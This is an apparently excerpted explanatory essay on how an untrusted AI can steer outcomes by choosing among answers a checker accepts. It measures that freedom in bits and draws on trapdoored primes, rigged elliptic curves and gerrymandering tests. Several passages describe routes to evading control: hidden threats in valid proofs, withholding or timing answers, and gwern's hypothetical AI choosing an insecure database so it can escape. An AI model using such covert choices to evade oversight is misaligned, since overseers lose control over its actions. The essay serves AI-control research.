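# Influence that remains when many different answers all pass verification

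## What does a checker confirm, and what does it leave open?

Verification lets people use an answer without trusting whoever supplied it. An untrusted party returns an answer, and a program applies a fixed rule to accept or reject it. Programmers, cryptographers and mathematicians have long worked this way, and some AI-safety researchers hope to get useful work out of AI systems the same way, even where nobody can vouch for the systems' aims. But many questions have more than one right answer, sometimes astronomically many, and the program accepts any of them. Whoever supplies the answer can therefore choose among them, and can use that choice to steer what happens next.

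The answerer is the untrusted party, and the checker is the trusted program. An answer to a question is valid if the checker accepts it.

### Search problems and witnesses

Complexity theorists, the computer scientists who study how much work problems take, call questions of this kind search problems. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) define a search problem as a relation R, a set of pairs (x, y) in which x is a question and y is a valid answer to it. Some questions may have no valid answer. For the others, solving the problem means finding any y such that (x, y) belongs to R, and the definition does not rank one valid answer above another.

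The standard example is satisfiability. A formula joins true-or-false variables into clauses, and a valid answer is an assignment of values that makes every clause true. With two variables, a and b, there are four possible assignments, and adding clauses one at a time whittles them down:

| Clauses in the formula | Valid answers |
|---|---|
| (a or b) | a alone true; b alone true; both true |
| the same, plus (a or not b) | a alone true; both true |
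| the same, plus (not a or b) | both true |
| the same, plus (not a or not b) | none |

A program checks an assignment by substituting the values and going through the clauses once, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the formula. Finding a satisfying assignment can be far harder. A formula with 300 variables has 2^300 possible assignments, about 2 × 10^90. Good solvers skip most of them on most formulas, but every known method needs exponential work on the hardest formulas. A satisfying assignment is called a witness because it shows by itself that the formula can be satisfied.

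### NP, coNP and certificates

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) describes NP as the problems where finding a solution is hard and checking it is easy. That works as a rule of thumb, but the definition requires only that checking be easy. The P versus NP question is whether finding a solution is ever truly hard. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) states it informally as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable.

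That question was still open in late November 2026, and most computer scientists expected the answer to be no (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The gap between finding and checking is also the reason to consult an untrusted answerer, since an asker who could find answers as easily as check them would not need one.

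coNP, the counterpart of NP, is the class of questions for which every "no" has a witness that can be checked quickly. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is one such question, because a single satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no. A "yes" is harder to check. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a solver reporting "satisfiable" can provide an assignment for anyone to check, while a bare report of "unsatisfiable" or "optimal" leaves nothing to inspect. Security analysts depend on such reports when they conclude that no attack path exists.

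The remedy is a certificate, extra data that lets the checker confirm the answer quickly. In Philipp's example, the four-clause formula in the last row of the table, the certificate takes two steps. If a is false, the first clause forces b to be true and the second clause fails, so a must be true. But if a is true, the third clause forces b to be true and the fourth clause fails, so no assignment satisfies the formula. Each step lists which clauses to use and in what order, so the checker does no searching and its code can stay small. The certificate may be long, though, and unless NP and coNP are equal, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind.

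### Provers and proof checkers

In mathematics, the question is a theorem and the answer is a proof. A formal proof is written out down to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check every step. The software is called a "proof assistant" or "theorem prover", and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, uses the two terms interchangeably. Strictly, a prover searches for a proof, while a proof checker confirms that every step of a finished proof follows. In Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, a small core called the kernel does the checking. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code.

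Any system can search for a proof, including a language model. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a product in which a model develops the proof and a separate checker verifies each step. *Generative Logic* (2025) adopts for its prover the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small program be able to check a system's proofs independently.

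Checking a proof can take far less work than writing one. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, by Hales's figures. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that a new kernel named con-leche rechecks the whole library in about 100 seconds. Some proofs take much more computing power to check. Anthropic's AI system wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, reports that the first attempt to compile them ran out of memory and the second succeeded on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

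### What the verdict leaves out

A checker takes a question, an answer and, if there is one, a certificate. It accepts if the question-answer pair belongs to R and rejects if not. How the answerer chose the answer is not an input, so an answerer that picked a valid answer at random gets the same verdict as one that picked the valid answer that best served its own purpose.

Suppose that in the formula above, a means buying from firm A and b means buying from firm B, and the asker's only rule is the first clause, which requires buying from at least one of them. "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all pass. An answerer with a stake in firm B can return "B alone" every time, and the log will contain only acceptances.

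Realistic questions allow many more valid answers. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of finding a large clique, a group of points in a network that all connect to one another. A network may contain many large cliques, and a correct procedure may output any of them. Satisfiable formulas can have exponentially many satisfying assignments. Discretion is the answerer's freedom to choose among valid answers, and it can be counted in bits.

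A carelessly written rule can widen the choice of valid answers, because an answer is valid if it passes the rule as written. Xena shows how easily such mistakes happen, with a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero. That mistake does little harm, since no proof of a false statement will pass. It is worse if the asker forgets a requirement that answers should meet, because answers nobody wanted then become valid, and the checker is working correctly when it accepts them.

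### Three routes of influence

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010), an early statement of the problem by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, imagines a brilliant genie that wants to destroy civilization and is shut in a bottle whose only opening is an automatic filter. Christiano thought it plainly inadequate to let out only correct solutions, and proposed a scheme, later withdrawn, for extracting a solution that the genie had not picked. A commenter, jimrandomh, explained that the threat is correct information with its other "degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you", since the proof checker already catches wrong information.

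An answer that passes verification can still influence the world when someone uses it. Christiano's example is a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies and is also a destructive AI. Running the program is enough to cause harm, even if nobody reads its code.

A verified answer can also influence its readers, even if nobody ever uses it. Christiano suggested that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might still contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence. In 2010 a machine-made proof of that conjecture was hypothetical. Basu and Sabin report that on November 20, 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented one produced with the help of the company's model Claude. Nobody has suggested that it contains anything but mathematics. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives two reasons not to rely much on machine-checkable proofs as a safeguard.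 The first is this risk to readers, since any verification mechanism is likely to have weaknesses, especially if a person ever sees the output. The second is that people know how to formally verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI.

Even when a question has exactly one valid answer, an answerer can still exert influence by choosing whether and when to send it. Christiano dealt with timing by having the filter accept messages only in the first ten minutes and always report at exactly ten minutes. Silence is harder to deal with because it looks the same whether no valid answer exists, the answerer failed to find one, or the answerer held one back. Certificates help to a degree. If the asker insists on either a witness or a refutation, the asker won't take silence to mean that no valid answer exists, but still can't tell whether the answerer failed to find out or held back what it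 found.

An answerer can also have a choice of certificates. The four-clause formula has only one correct verdict, but its refutation could start by establishing that a is true, that a is false, that b is true or that b is false. The answerer's choice among these four refutations reaches nobody if the checker discards the certificate after use and passes on only the verdict.

### Proof-carrying output

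In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an arrangement in which a person writes a specification, an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a "little proof checker" confirms the proof. An older model for this is proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted source supplies a program with such a proof and the recipient only has to check the proof.

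In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from programs to AI outputs and call it proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a predicate φ, a rule that a computer can always decide. An output y for a signed input x is compliant exactly when φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system returns y with a machine-checkable proof, and an independent validator checks the proof. Before acting on the output, the user commits the query, the specification, the output, the validator's version, a timestamp and the proof to an append-only ledger. The user reveals the proof only in an audit.

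The ledger is the main contribution, and Avni and colleagues give it four properties. Binding prevents anyone from replacing a record later, and hiding keeps its contents secret until the audit. Temporal ordering fixes the sequence of events, and audit correctness makes the later inspection reliable. Together, these properties stop anyone from later denying what the system decided. Avni and colleagues treat free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification as separate problems.

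Compliance in this sense is a search problem, with the same gap as any other. If φ accepts both y₁ and y₂ for the same x, a proof that y₁ complies does not explain why the system returned y₁ rather than y₂. Avni and colleagues' abstract does not list the choice among compliant outputs as either guaranteed or excluded. How much this matters depends on the application, and it differs across their three case studies. In tax computation, the rules may fix a single amount, which leaves nothing to choose. A safety rule for an autonomous vehicle will usually permit many trajectories, and a transparency rule for recommendations could permit most of a catalogue. The ledger may still help after the fact, since a long series of recorded outputs could reveal a bias toward one firm that no single output would show.

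### Two assumptions

This freedom is easier to study by itself if we assume that the checker has no bugs and that the answerer has no channel to the outside except the answer it submits, with the timing fixed in advance as in Christiano's filter. Real systems only approximate these conditions. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after they received a report of it. The file also got past a week-old version of an independent checker through a second, unrelated bug. Philipp found soundness defects in three other proof checkers. Con-leche comes with a proof of its own consistency, but errors in the compiler or runtime beneath it could still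 let a false proof through. For this reason, Lean now lets users recheck a project with several kernels at once.

Better engineering can keep shrinking that problem, because a good enough checker rejects a false disproof. But even a perfect checker would accept "B alone" from an answerer with a stake in firm B, because that answer is valid.

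## How can the freedom to choose among valid answers be measured?

A choice between two options carries one bit of freedom, and each doubling of the number of options adds another bit. An answerer with N valid answers can return any of them or stay silent, so it has N + 1 options and log₂(N + 1) bits of freedom.

### Counting the valid answers

If a rule says the asker must buy from at least one of firms A and B, the valid answers are A, B and both. The answerer can also stay silent, so it has four options, or two bits of freedom. If the asker adds clauses until only "both" is valid, the answerer still has one bit, because it can give that answer or stay silent. If no answer is valid, it has zero bits.

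Bits add up when parts of an answer can vary independently. Suppose a report would pass with either of two synonyms in each of forty places. It then has 2^40 valid versions, about a trillion, and the choice among them carries 40 bits, enough to spell out five letters at eight bits per letter.

The number of valid answers sets an upper limit on how much the answerer can convey or steer by its choice. Computing this number is often impractical. For example, counting a formula's satisfying assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any, since a nonzero count means it does. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, a proposal for getting useful answers out of an untrusted AI, suggests estimating the number from similar problems, such as easier ones with known solutions. The count also doesn't reflect what the answerer wants, so a trillion versions that differ only in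 their synonyms get the same count as a trillion different designs for a power grid.

### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure based on the chooser's own preferences. It ranks all possible outcomes by those preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome the chooser got. The optimization power in bits is minus log₂ of that share. If the share is one in a million, the chooser has exerted about 20 bits.

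Suppose the answerer has a stake in firm B and prefers "B alone", then "both", then "A alone". If it returns "B alone", only that one of the three valid answers ranks at least as high in its preferences, so it scores log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits. "Both" would score 0.6 bits and "A alone" would score 0. With N valid answers and no ties, an answerer that gets its favorite scores log₂ N. This equals the earlier count without the option of silence.

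The score also separates the work the answerer does for the asker from the work it does for itself. Suppose a formula with 300 variables has 2^60 satisfying assignments. These make up 2^-240 of all assignments, so finding any one of them takes 240 bits of work, all of which the asker wanted. Picking the answerer's favorite among the 2^60 adds 60 bits that the asker did not request and the checker cannot detect.

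Calculating the score requires two things that the asker may not know. The first is the baseline. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that nobody has said exactly what "a million random tries" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) supplies a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the chooser did nothing or took some default action. The score depends on which default is used. If buyers left to themselves would pick "both" 80 percent of the time and each firm alone 10 percent of the time, "B alone" scores 3.3 bits instead of 1.6.

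The other is the chooser's preferences. Yudkowsky himself asks how anyone could know that a mind did not want exactly the random-looking string that 30 coin flips produced. An observer has to use some of the evidence to work out what the chooser wants before using the rest to measure how well the chooser gets it. If the three answers were equally likely, seven "B alone" answers in a row would happen by chance once in 2,187 times. But an auditor who had not suspected firm B beforehand should give that figure less weight, because seven in a row of any other answer would have looked just as odd.

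Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure ignores how many attempts the chooser made, so it tracks results rather than effort. This matters little to an asker, because a harmful answer does the same damage whether the answerer found it in a second or in a year.

### A cap on the chance of harm

An asker who doesn't know the answerer's preferences can still ask how much likelier harm becomes when the answerer does the choosing. The comparison needs a neutral distribution Q, which gives each valid answer the probability it would have if nobody with a stake picked it. The simplest Q makes all valid answers equally likely. Let P(y) be the probability that the answerer returns y. Then define

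D = log₂ of the largest value of P(y)/Q(y) over all valid answers y.

If D is 3, the answerer makes no answer more than eight times as likely as neutral choice would. D can be called the "worst-case divergence" for simplicity. Information theorists call it the Rényi divergence of order infinity, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) defines it the same way but with natural logarithms.

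The bound on harm follows in two lines. The base rate of harm, b, is the sum of Q(y) over all harmful valid answers. The chance that the answerer's choice does harm is the sum of P(y) over the same answers, and each P(y) is at most 2^D × Q(y). Therefore

chance of harm ≤ 2^D × b.

This cap holds even if nobody knows which answers are harmful. *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) gives the general form, in which D equals the logarithm of the largest ratio P(A)/Q(A) over all events A. "The answer causes harm" is one such event, so the cap also covers dangers that the asker never thought of.

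| Base rate of harm | 1 bit | 3 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0008% | 0.1% | no guarantee |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 80% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With a base rate of one in a million, three bits of freedom allow a probability of at most eight in a million, and ten bits allow at most about one in a thousand. Twenty bits multiply the base rate by 1,048,576, which puts the limit above 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. In general, the bound is useful only if the asker leaves fewer than log₂(1/b) bits of freedom, where b is the base rate.

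Nobody can tighten the bound without more information, because an answerer held to three bits can make every harmful answer exactly eight times as likely and the harmless ones less likely to compensate. An unrestricted answerer can return its favorite answer every time. If there are N equally likely valid answers, D is then log₂ N, and the bound is N × b, which is the number of harmful valid answers. If even one valid answer is harmful, the bound is useless, because it is at least 1 and no probability can exceed 1.

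So the bound helps only if something outside the answerer limits its choice. Suppose a trusted program could draw eight valid answers at random from Q and let the answerer pick one. The pick can do harm only if at least one of the eight is harmful, and the chance of that is at most 8 × b. The freedom to pick therefore multiplies the risk by at most eight, or three bits. Fischer's proposal gets a similar effect with random constraints that leave only a few valid answers.

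The same reasoning works for harms of different sizes, because expected damage also grows by a factor of at most 2^D. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, an AI design that picks at random from the top fraction q of its options, relies on this. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline.

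### Why an average gives a weaker guarantee

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, is the more familiar way to compare two distributions. It is the average of log₂(P(y)/Q(y)) over the answers the answerer actually gives. The 2012 paper on the two divergences shows that KL never exceeds the worst-case divergence, D. Capping D therefore also caps KL, but the reverse is not true.

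KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when an answerer occasionally departs far from neutral choice. Suppose a neutral choice would be harmful one time in a million, and the answerer chooses neutrally nine times out of ten and returns a harmful answer the tenth time. This makes harm 100,000 times more likely, but the KL divergence is only about 1.5 bits. The worst-case divergence is 16.6 bits.

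For a fixed KL budget, the most the answerer can do is shift probability onto the harmful answers and leave everything else in proportion. If it raises the chance of harm to p, the divergence is at least p × log₂(1/b) − 1, and rearranging gives

p ≤ (KL + 1) / log₂(1/b).

With three bits of KL divergence and a base rate of one in a million, the formula allows harm up to 20 percent of the time, and the exact maximum is about 18.5 percent. Three bits of worst-case divergence allow it 0.0008 percent of the time. A lower base rate doesn't reduce the KL limit much, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the base rate. At one in a trillion, three bits of KL divergence still allow harm about 8.6 percent of the time.

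The two measures also differ when the answerer steers only slightly. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) shows that when the answerer tilts the neutral probabilities by a small amount t, the worst-case divergence grows in proportion to t, while divergences of finite order grow in proportion to t². If two answers are equally likely under the neutral probabilities and the answerer returns one of them 51 percent of the time, the worst-case divergence is 0.029 bits and KL is 0.00029 bits, about a hundred times smaller.

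KL is still the right measure for an auditor, since it is the average evidence of steering that each answer provides. At 0.00029 bits an answer, an auditor who starts from even odds and knows exactly which tilt to look for needs about 35,000 answers to reach odds of a thousand to one. The worst case is more useful to someone deciding whether to act on the next answer. Privacy researchers also chose the worst case, because a guarantee that held only on average could expose a few people completely. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), an algorithm is differentially private if the worst-case divergence between its outputs stays below a set limit whenever one person's record changes.

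### Repeated questions, silence and timing

Bits add up across questions because the probability ratios multiply. If the asker limits the answerer to three bits on each question, regardless of what came before, then no sequence of ten answers can be more than 2^30 times as likely as it would be under neutral choice.

How much this freedom matters depends on the kind of harm. If each answer is dangerous or safe by itself, the risks add. A thousand questions at three bits each, with a base rate of one in a million per answer, give at most a 0.8 percent chance of any harm. The risk is greater if the answers can do harm in combination, like parts that somebody later assembles. If neutral choice would produce the harmful combination once in 10^30 times, the safety margin is about 100 bits, and 34 questions at three bits each are enough to use it up.

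The measure should also count the choice of whether to answer at all. In the comments on Fischer's post, Lucius pointed out that an answerer can systematically choose which questions to answer, which gives it one bit per question even if each has a single right answer. Over eight thousand questions, that adds up to a kilobyte. Lucius thought "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte" might be enough to conquer the world. Fischer agreed, and expected worse if the answerer could trick people into asking more questions, asking different ones, or loosening the safety rule.

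Retries increase the influence an answerer gains by withholding answers. Suppose a trusted program draws one valid answer at random and the answerer can only approve or veto it. Without retries, the answerer has one bit of choice. If each veto leads to a fresh draw and the asker tolerates ten vetoes, the answerer is in effect choosing among eleven draws, which is about 3.5 bits. If the asker never stops retrying, the answerer can veto every draw until the valid answer it wants comes up.

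Response time adds bits in the same way. If the answerer can reply at any second within an hour, it can choose among 3,600 moments, which adds 11.8 bits to those from the content. If timing is measured to the millisecond, the hour adds 21.8 bits, enough to make a harm with a base rate of one in a million likely if that harm could depend on the timing. Lucius, like Christiano, would remove these bits by delivering the answer at a fixed time.

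### One bit and the choice of a database

In the same 2024 discussion, the pseudonymous writer gwern tested the idea that a few bits are harmless with a hypothetical. Under heavy safety constraints, somebody asks a powerful AI for a plan to cure cancer and gets back a long list of cloud-computing steps. The plan stores its results and backups in MongoDB, a common database program, and nobody sets a unique password. Within hours, a search engine for exposed machines has indexed the databases, strangers have copied the backups, and the AI is circulating online. In this first version, the AI has no hidden aim in leaving security out of its plan, since it was asked only about cancer.

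Then gwern gave the AI exactly one bit of hidden influence, the choice between MongoDB and PostgreSQL at the database step. Both are respectable options, but by gwern's account, MongoDB shipped with default login details, a weakness that PostgreSQL's developers had fixed in the 1990s. The AI always picks MongoDB by dropping any candidate plan that uses PostgreSQL. The reviewers see only plans that use MongoDB and give truthful reasons for it, and they approve one. The chance of escape rises to nearly 100 percent.

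One commenter replied that this was an important bit, not a random one, and that controlling it would take far more than one bit of selection. In Fischer's scheme, an AI with two valid answers left can pick one of two complete plans, but it can't flip whichever bit of the plan it likes. Fischer agreed, and added that measuring optimization in bits was "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight".

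Gwern's arithmetic is correct by the worst-case measure, though. If half of all neutrally chosen plans use MongoDB and those plans lead to escape, an AI that always picks MongoDB makes each of them twice as likely and rules out the others, so D is exactly one bit. Yudkowsky's measure also gives one bit, since half the plans are as good by the AI's standards. Neither figure reflects that the database matters more than the thousand other choices in the plan, or that the AI was clever enough to know this.

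The commenter is right about the effect of one bit in Fischer's scheme. If chance leaves two plans, both will use PostgreSQL a quarter of the time, leaving the AI no insecure plan to pick. Its chance of escape therefore rises from 50 to 75 percent, not to 100. "Far more than one bit" is still too strong for this example, because with eight leftover plans, or three bits, the chance is already 99.6 percent. The phrase fits better if the AI may pick any one of a plan's choices and set it as it likes. With a thousand two-way choices, the AI has 2,000 options, or 11 bits by the simple count, even though an AI that always uses its freedom on the database moves only one bit away from neutral choice.

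All of these figures are within the 2^D bound. At a base rate of 50 percent, a single bit can double the rate to 100 percent, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Gwern's larger point was that where many ordinary options are unsafe, even slight steering can cause a large absolute rise in failures. If only one plan in a million were insecure, the same bit could raise the risk to at most two in a million.

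gwern and Fischer disagreed mainly about how common dangerous answers are among valid ones. *How to safely use an optimizer* rests on the argument that they must be rare, because a plan to take over the world is very hard to devise. gwern answered that computer systems are insecure by default, so a plan can let the AI escape simply by omitting the hard work of securing them. Fischer thought that people could prevent ordinary leaks by keeping the AI's machine off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different machine. This did little to reassure gwern, since people had already connected language models to the internet when it would have been more cautious not to. Another commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for any really ambitious request, because the technology involved could be used to seize power. Fischer had limited the argument to modest goals for much the same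 reason.

Neither side offered data, and the data would be hard to collect. An asker with a neutral source of plans could test a sample, but would need to find about three million harmless plans in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a million plans from that source are harmful. The tests would also have to detect harmful plans, and gwern's reviewers had read theirs in detail without noticing the missing password.

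## Have valid answers been chosen for hidden purposes before?

Cryptographers and election lawyers faced this problem before anyone worried about it in AI. A standards body publishes a number that passes every public test, or a legislature enacts a map that meets every written rule, and the people affected wonder why that one was chosen. Researchers have taken the role of a dishonest party choosing primes and elliptic curves to test how much such a party could do undetected. Legislatures have been suspected of choosing electoral maps for hidden purposes in real cases, and courts have ruled on them.

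### A prime number with a hidden weakness

Much internet encryption has relied on the discrete logarithm problem. A user raises a base g to a secret power x and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime p. Computing this remainder from x is easy, but recovering x from the remainder is very hard if p is large and ordinary. Two common methods, Diffie–Hellman key exchange and the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), depend on this difficulty. The prime is public and many users can share one, so somebody has to choose it. A checker can confirm that p is prime, that it has the right length and that p − 1 has a prime factor of the recommended size.

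Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, built a 1024-bit prime p that passes these checks but is weak against whoever made it. The best general attack, the number field sieve, starts from two polynomials that share a root modulo p. For a few primes, there is a pair with exceptionally small coefficients, which makes the attack far faster. Finding such a pair from p alone is hard. In 1992, Gordon suggested choosing the polynomials first, computing p from them, and publishing only p.

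Fried and colleagues picked a polynomial f of degree six with coefficients of up to 11 bits. They then looked for a partner polynomial with two large coefficients until the resulting p was prime and p − 1 had a 160-bit prime factor. The search took the equivalent of 12 hours on one processor core. Using the hidden polynomials to attack the prime took about 400 core-years, spread over two months on academic computers. Nearly all of that work is done only once per prime. Afterward, the team could recover an individual secret in 80 minutes on a few hundred cores. By comparison, the record attack on a much shorter, ordinary 768-bit prime had taken about 5,000 core-years.

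An outsider who guesses f can confirm the trapdoor quickly by computing the roots of f modulo p and checking whether one is a ratio of suitably small numbers. But there are slightly more than 2^80 candidates for f, and trying them all would take at least as much computation as breaking the encryption by a standard method that needs no trapdoor.

Polynomial pairs of these sizes can produce at most about 2^420 primes, while more than 2^1000 primes would pass the checks. Picking a trapdoored prime therefore takes at least 580 bits of selection, and someone who doesn't know f can't see any of it.

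Cryptographers debated trapdoored primes at a conference panel in 1992, and most of the panelists thought a trapdoor would be hard to hide. The primes they discussed had 512 bits, which left less room to hide one. The US standard for DSA suggested deriving primes from a random seed but made publishing the seed optional, and few people published theirs. In 2015, 37 percent of the million most popular websites supported the same 1024-bit prime, which was built into the Apache web server without a seed. Fried and colleagues concluded that dismissing the risk had been a mistake. They estimated that the same attack would take 16 million times as much computation on a 2048-bit prime as on a 1024-bit one, so longer primes help even if nobody knows where they came from.

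### Elliptic curves and the choice of a procedure

Elliptic-curve cryptography also needs a shared public choice of the coefficients a and b in a curve y² = x³ + ax + b, computed modulo a prime. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) gives mock advice to a saboteur named Jerry, who controls that choice. Jerry knows a secret weakness that affects a small fraction of the curves that pass all public tests, and wants one of the weak curves to become the standard. The researchers had no real weakness to plant, so they used a harmless marker instead, a coefficient containing the characters BADA55 when written in base 16.

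Some standards make this easy by not explaining how their curves were chosen, as with a French curve from 2011 and a Chinese one from 2010. Other standards call their curves "verifiably random". The standard-setter publishes a seed, and users run it through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string, to confirm that it produces the curve's coefficient. Nobody knows how to work backward from a desired coefficient to a seed, but a dishonest standard-setter can try seeds until one gives a weak curve, then present that seed as the first one tried.

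Researchers searched for a seed that would generate an elliptic curve that passes the public tests and has a coefficient starting with BADA55EC. One curve in 2^32 has such a coefficient, and only about one in 2^15 passes their strict version of the tests, so the search needed about 2^47 seeds. A cluster of 41 graphics cards finished it in seven hours.

"Nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers are meant to stop this search. The standard-setter takes the seed from a familiar constant such as π or e, which nobody could have tampered with. Brainpool, a German consortium, adopted this approach after expressing skepticism about the unexplained seeds of the American curves. Jerry can no longer search through seeds, but still decides how to get from the constant to the curve. Bernstein and colleagues listed the decisions involved and wrote a program to try the combinations:

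| Decision | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Which constant, or its reciprocal | almost 34 |
| Where to start reading its digits | about 2 |
| Whether to round or cut off the last digit | about 1.5, since the results sometimes coincide |
| Which hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter that moves on to the next attempt | 9 |
| Length of the input | 6 |
| Order in which to store the bytes | 2 |
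| How to get the seed for one coefficient from the seed for the other | 8 |

These multiply to roughly 900,000 procedures, and the researchers put the total at about 2^20, or a million. The marker BADA55 appears in a coefficient about once in 136,000 curves, so around eight of the procedures should produce it by chance. The researchers picked one that did and wrote a justification for it. Their curve uses the newest standard hash function at its highest security level and the constant cos(1), on the grounds that earlier designs had already used sin(1) and e. Each decision sounds reasonable, and the published program does output that curve. If they had also varied the prime and the security criteria, they would have had more than 2^30 procedures.

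Users can confirm that the published procedure leads to the curve, but they can't see the procedures that Jerry tried and rejected. Bernstein and colleagues found that people shown a single procedure could hardly believe that a million others would have looked just as natural.

A nothing-up-my-sleeve number still limits the risk, because Jerry can search only the procedures that the public would accept, instead of as many seeds as Jerry's computers can test. If there are a million such procedures and the secret weakness affects one curve in a trillion, Jerry has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a weak curve. If the weakness affects one curve in a million, the chance is about 63 percent. The protection is only as reliable as the estimate of how many procedures the public would accept, and that number depends on psychology as much as mathematics.

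The researchers had the same problem, because their own readers might suspect them of generating a few curves and then picking out a funny string. To reassure readers, they published a second curve that also contains BADA55 but was made from a different constant by a different procedure.

Users also have to run the check. Bernstein and colleagues found that Brainpool's published procedure does not generate most of Brainpool's own curves, and they could find no earlier mention of the discrepancy. They did not accuse Brainpool of sabotage, and said their paper estimated what sabotage would require rather than recounting past cases. They also examined curves from Microsoft researchers, who used no hashing and took the first coefficient that met their stated criteria. They estimated that the choice of criteria still leaves enough freedom to select a curve with a weakness found in only one curve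 in a hundred thousand.

### Electoral maps and random walks

American states divide themselves into districts that each elect one member of Congress. Districts must typically have nearly equal populations, be in one piece and be reasonably compact. A vast number of maps satisfy these rules, and a party that controls the drawing can pick one that helps it win seats, a practice called gerrymandering.

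In 2012, Republican candidates in Pennsylvania won 13 of 18 seats with 48.77 percent of the vote. A lopsided result like this does not prove a gerrymander, because Democratic voters tend to cluster in cities, which can reduce their party's seats even on a map that nobody drew to hurt it. It is better to compare the map with other lawful maps of the same state, which researchers generate in large random collections called ensembles.

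Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, started from Pennsylvania's actual district map, represented as 9,060 precincts in 18 districts. At each step, their program picked a random precinct on a district boundary and moved it to the neighboring district if the new map was still valid. They counted a map as valid if its districts were in one piece, had no holes, were reasonably compact and had populations within 2 percent of equal.

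A long enough walk of this kind would give a fair sample of valid maps, but nobody knows how long is enough. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) compares the danger to a narrow neck between two regions. A walk that starts on one side may take so long to cross that it samples only the maps on that side. In Pennsylvania, several districts were still in roughly their original places after about a trillion (2^40) steps.

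Chikina and colleagues' test works even if the walk never gets far from the starting map. The test scores each map on the walk, and ε is the fraction of these maps, including the starting map, that score at least as extreme as the starting map. If the starting map were a random valid one, the chance of a fraction as small as ε would be at most √(2ε). The walk only has to be reversible, meaning that it looks statistically the same run forward or backward.

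The proof is short for the case where the starting map beats every other map on the walk. Let ρ be the chance that a random valid starting map does this on a walk of k steps. Because the walk is reversible, the steps leading up to any map behave like the steps leading away from it, so each of the k + 1 maps beats all the maps on both sides of it with probability at least ρ². Only one map can beat all the others, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore (k + 1) × ρ² ≤ 1, and ρ is at most 1/√(k + 1).

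Chikina and colleagues scored maps partly by how much the Democratic share of the vote varied between districts. This variation rises when a mapmaker packs one party's voters into a few districts. In one run of 2^40 steps, ε was 5.0 × 10^-11, so a random valid map would have a probability of at most 1.0 × 10^-5 of looking this extreme. That corresponds to 16.6 bits of selection, about enough to pick one map out of 100,000. Treating ε itself as the probability would give 34 bits, but the test takes a square root because it doesn't assume the walk samples well, and this removes slightly more than half of them. Chikina and colleagues show by example that no test this general could do much better.

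The tester also has some freedom, and could try many scores and report the one that makes a map look worst, much as Jerry did with procedures. Chikina and colleagues therefore used two simple scores, one of which had a history in gerrymandering debates before the map was drawn, and reported strong results for both under four definitions of compactness. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) refined the method in a follow-up, *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, to distinguish extremely unusual maps from merely atypical ones. By then, one of these researchers had used such tests successfully in court cases in Pennsylvania and North Carolina.

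### What belongs in the comparison?

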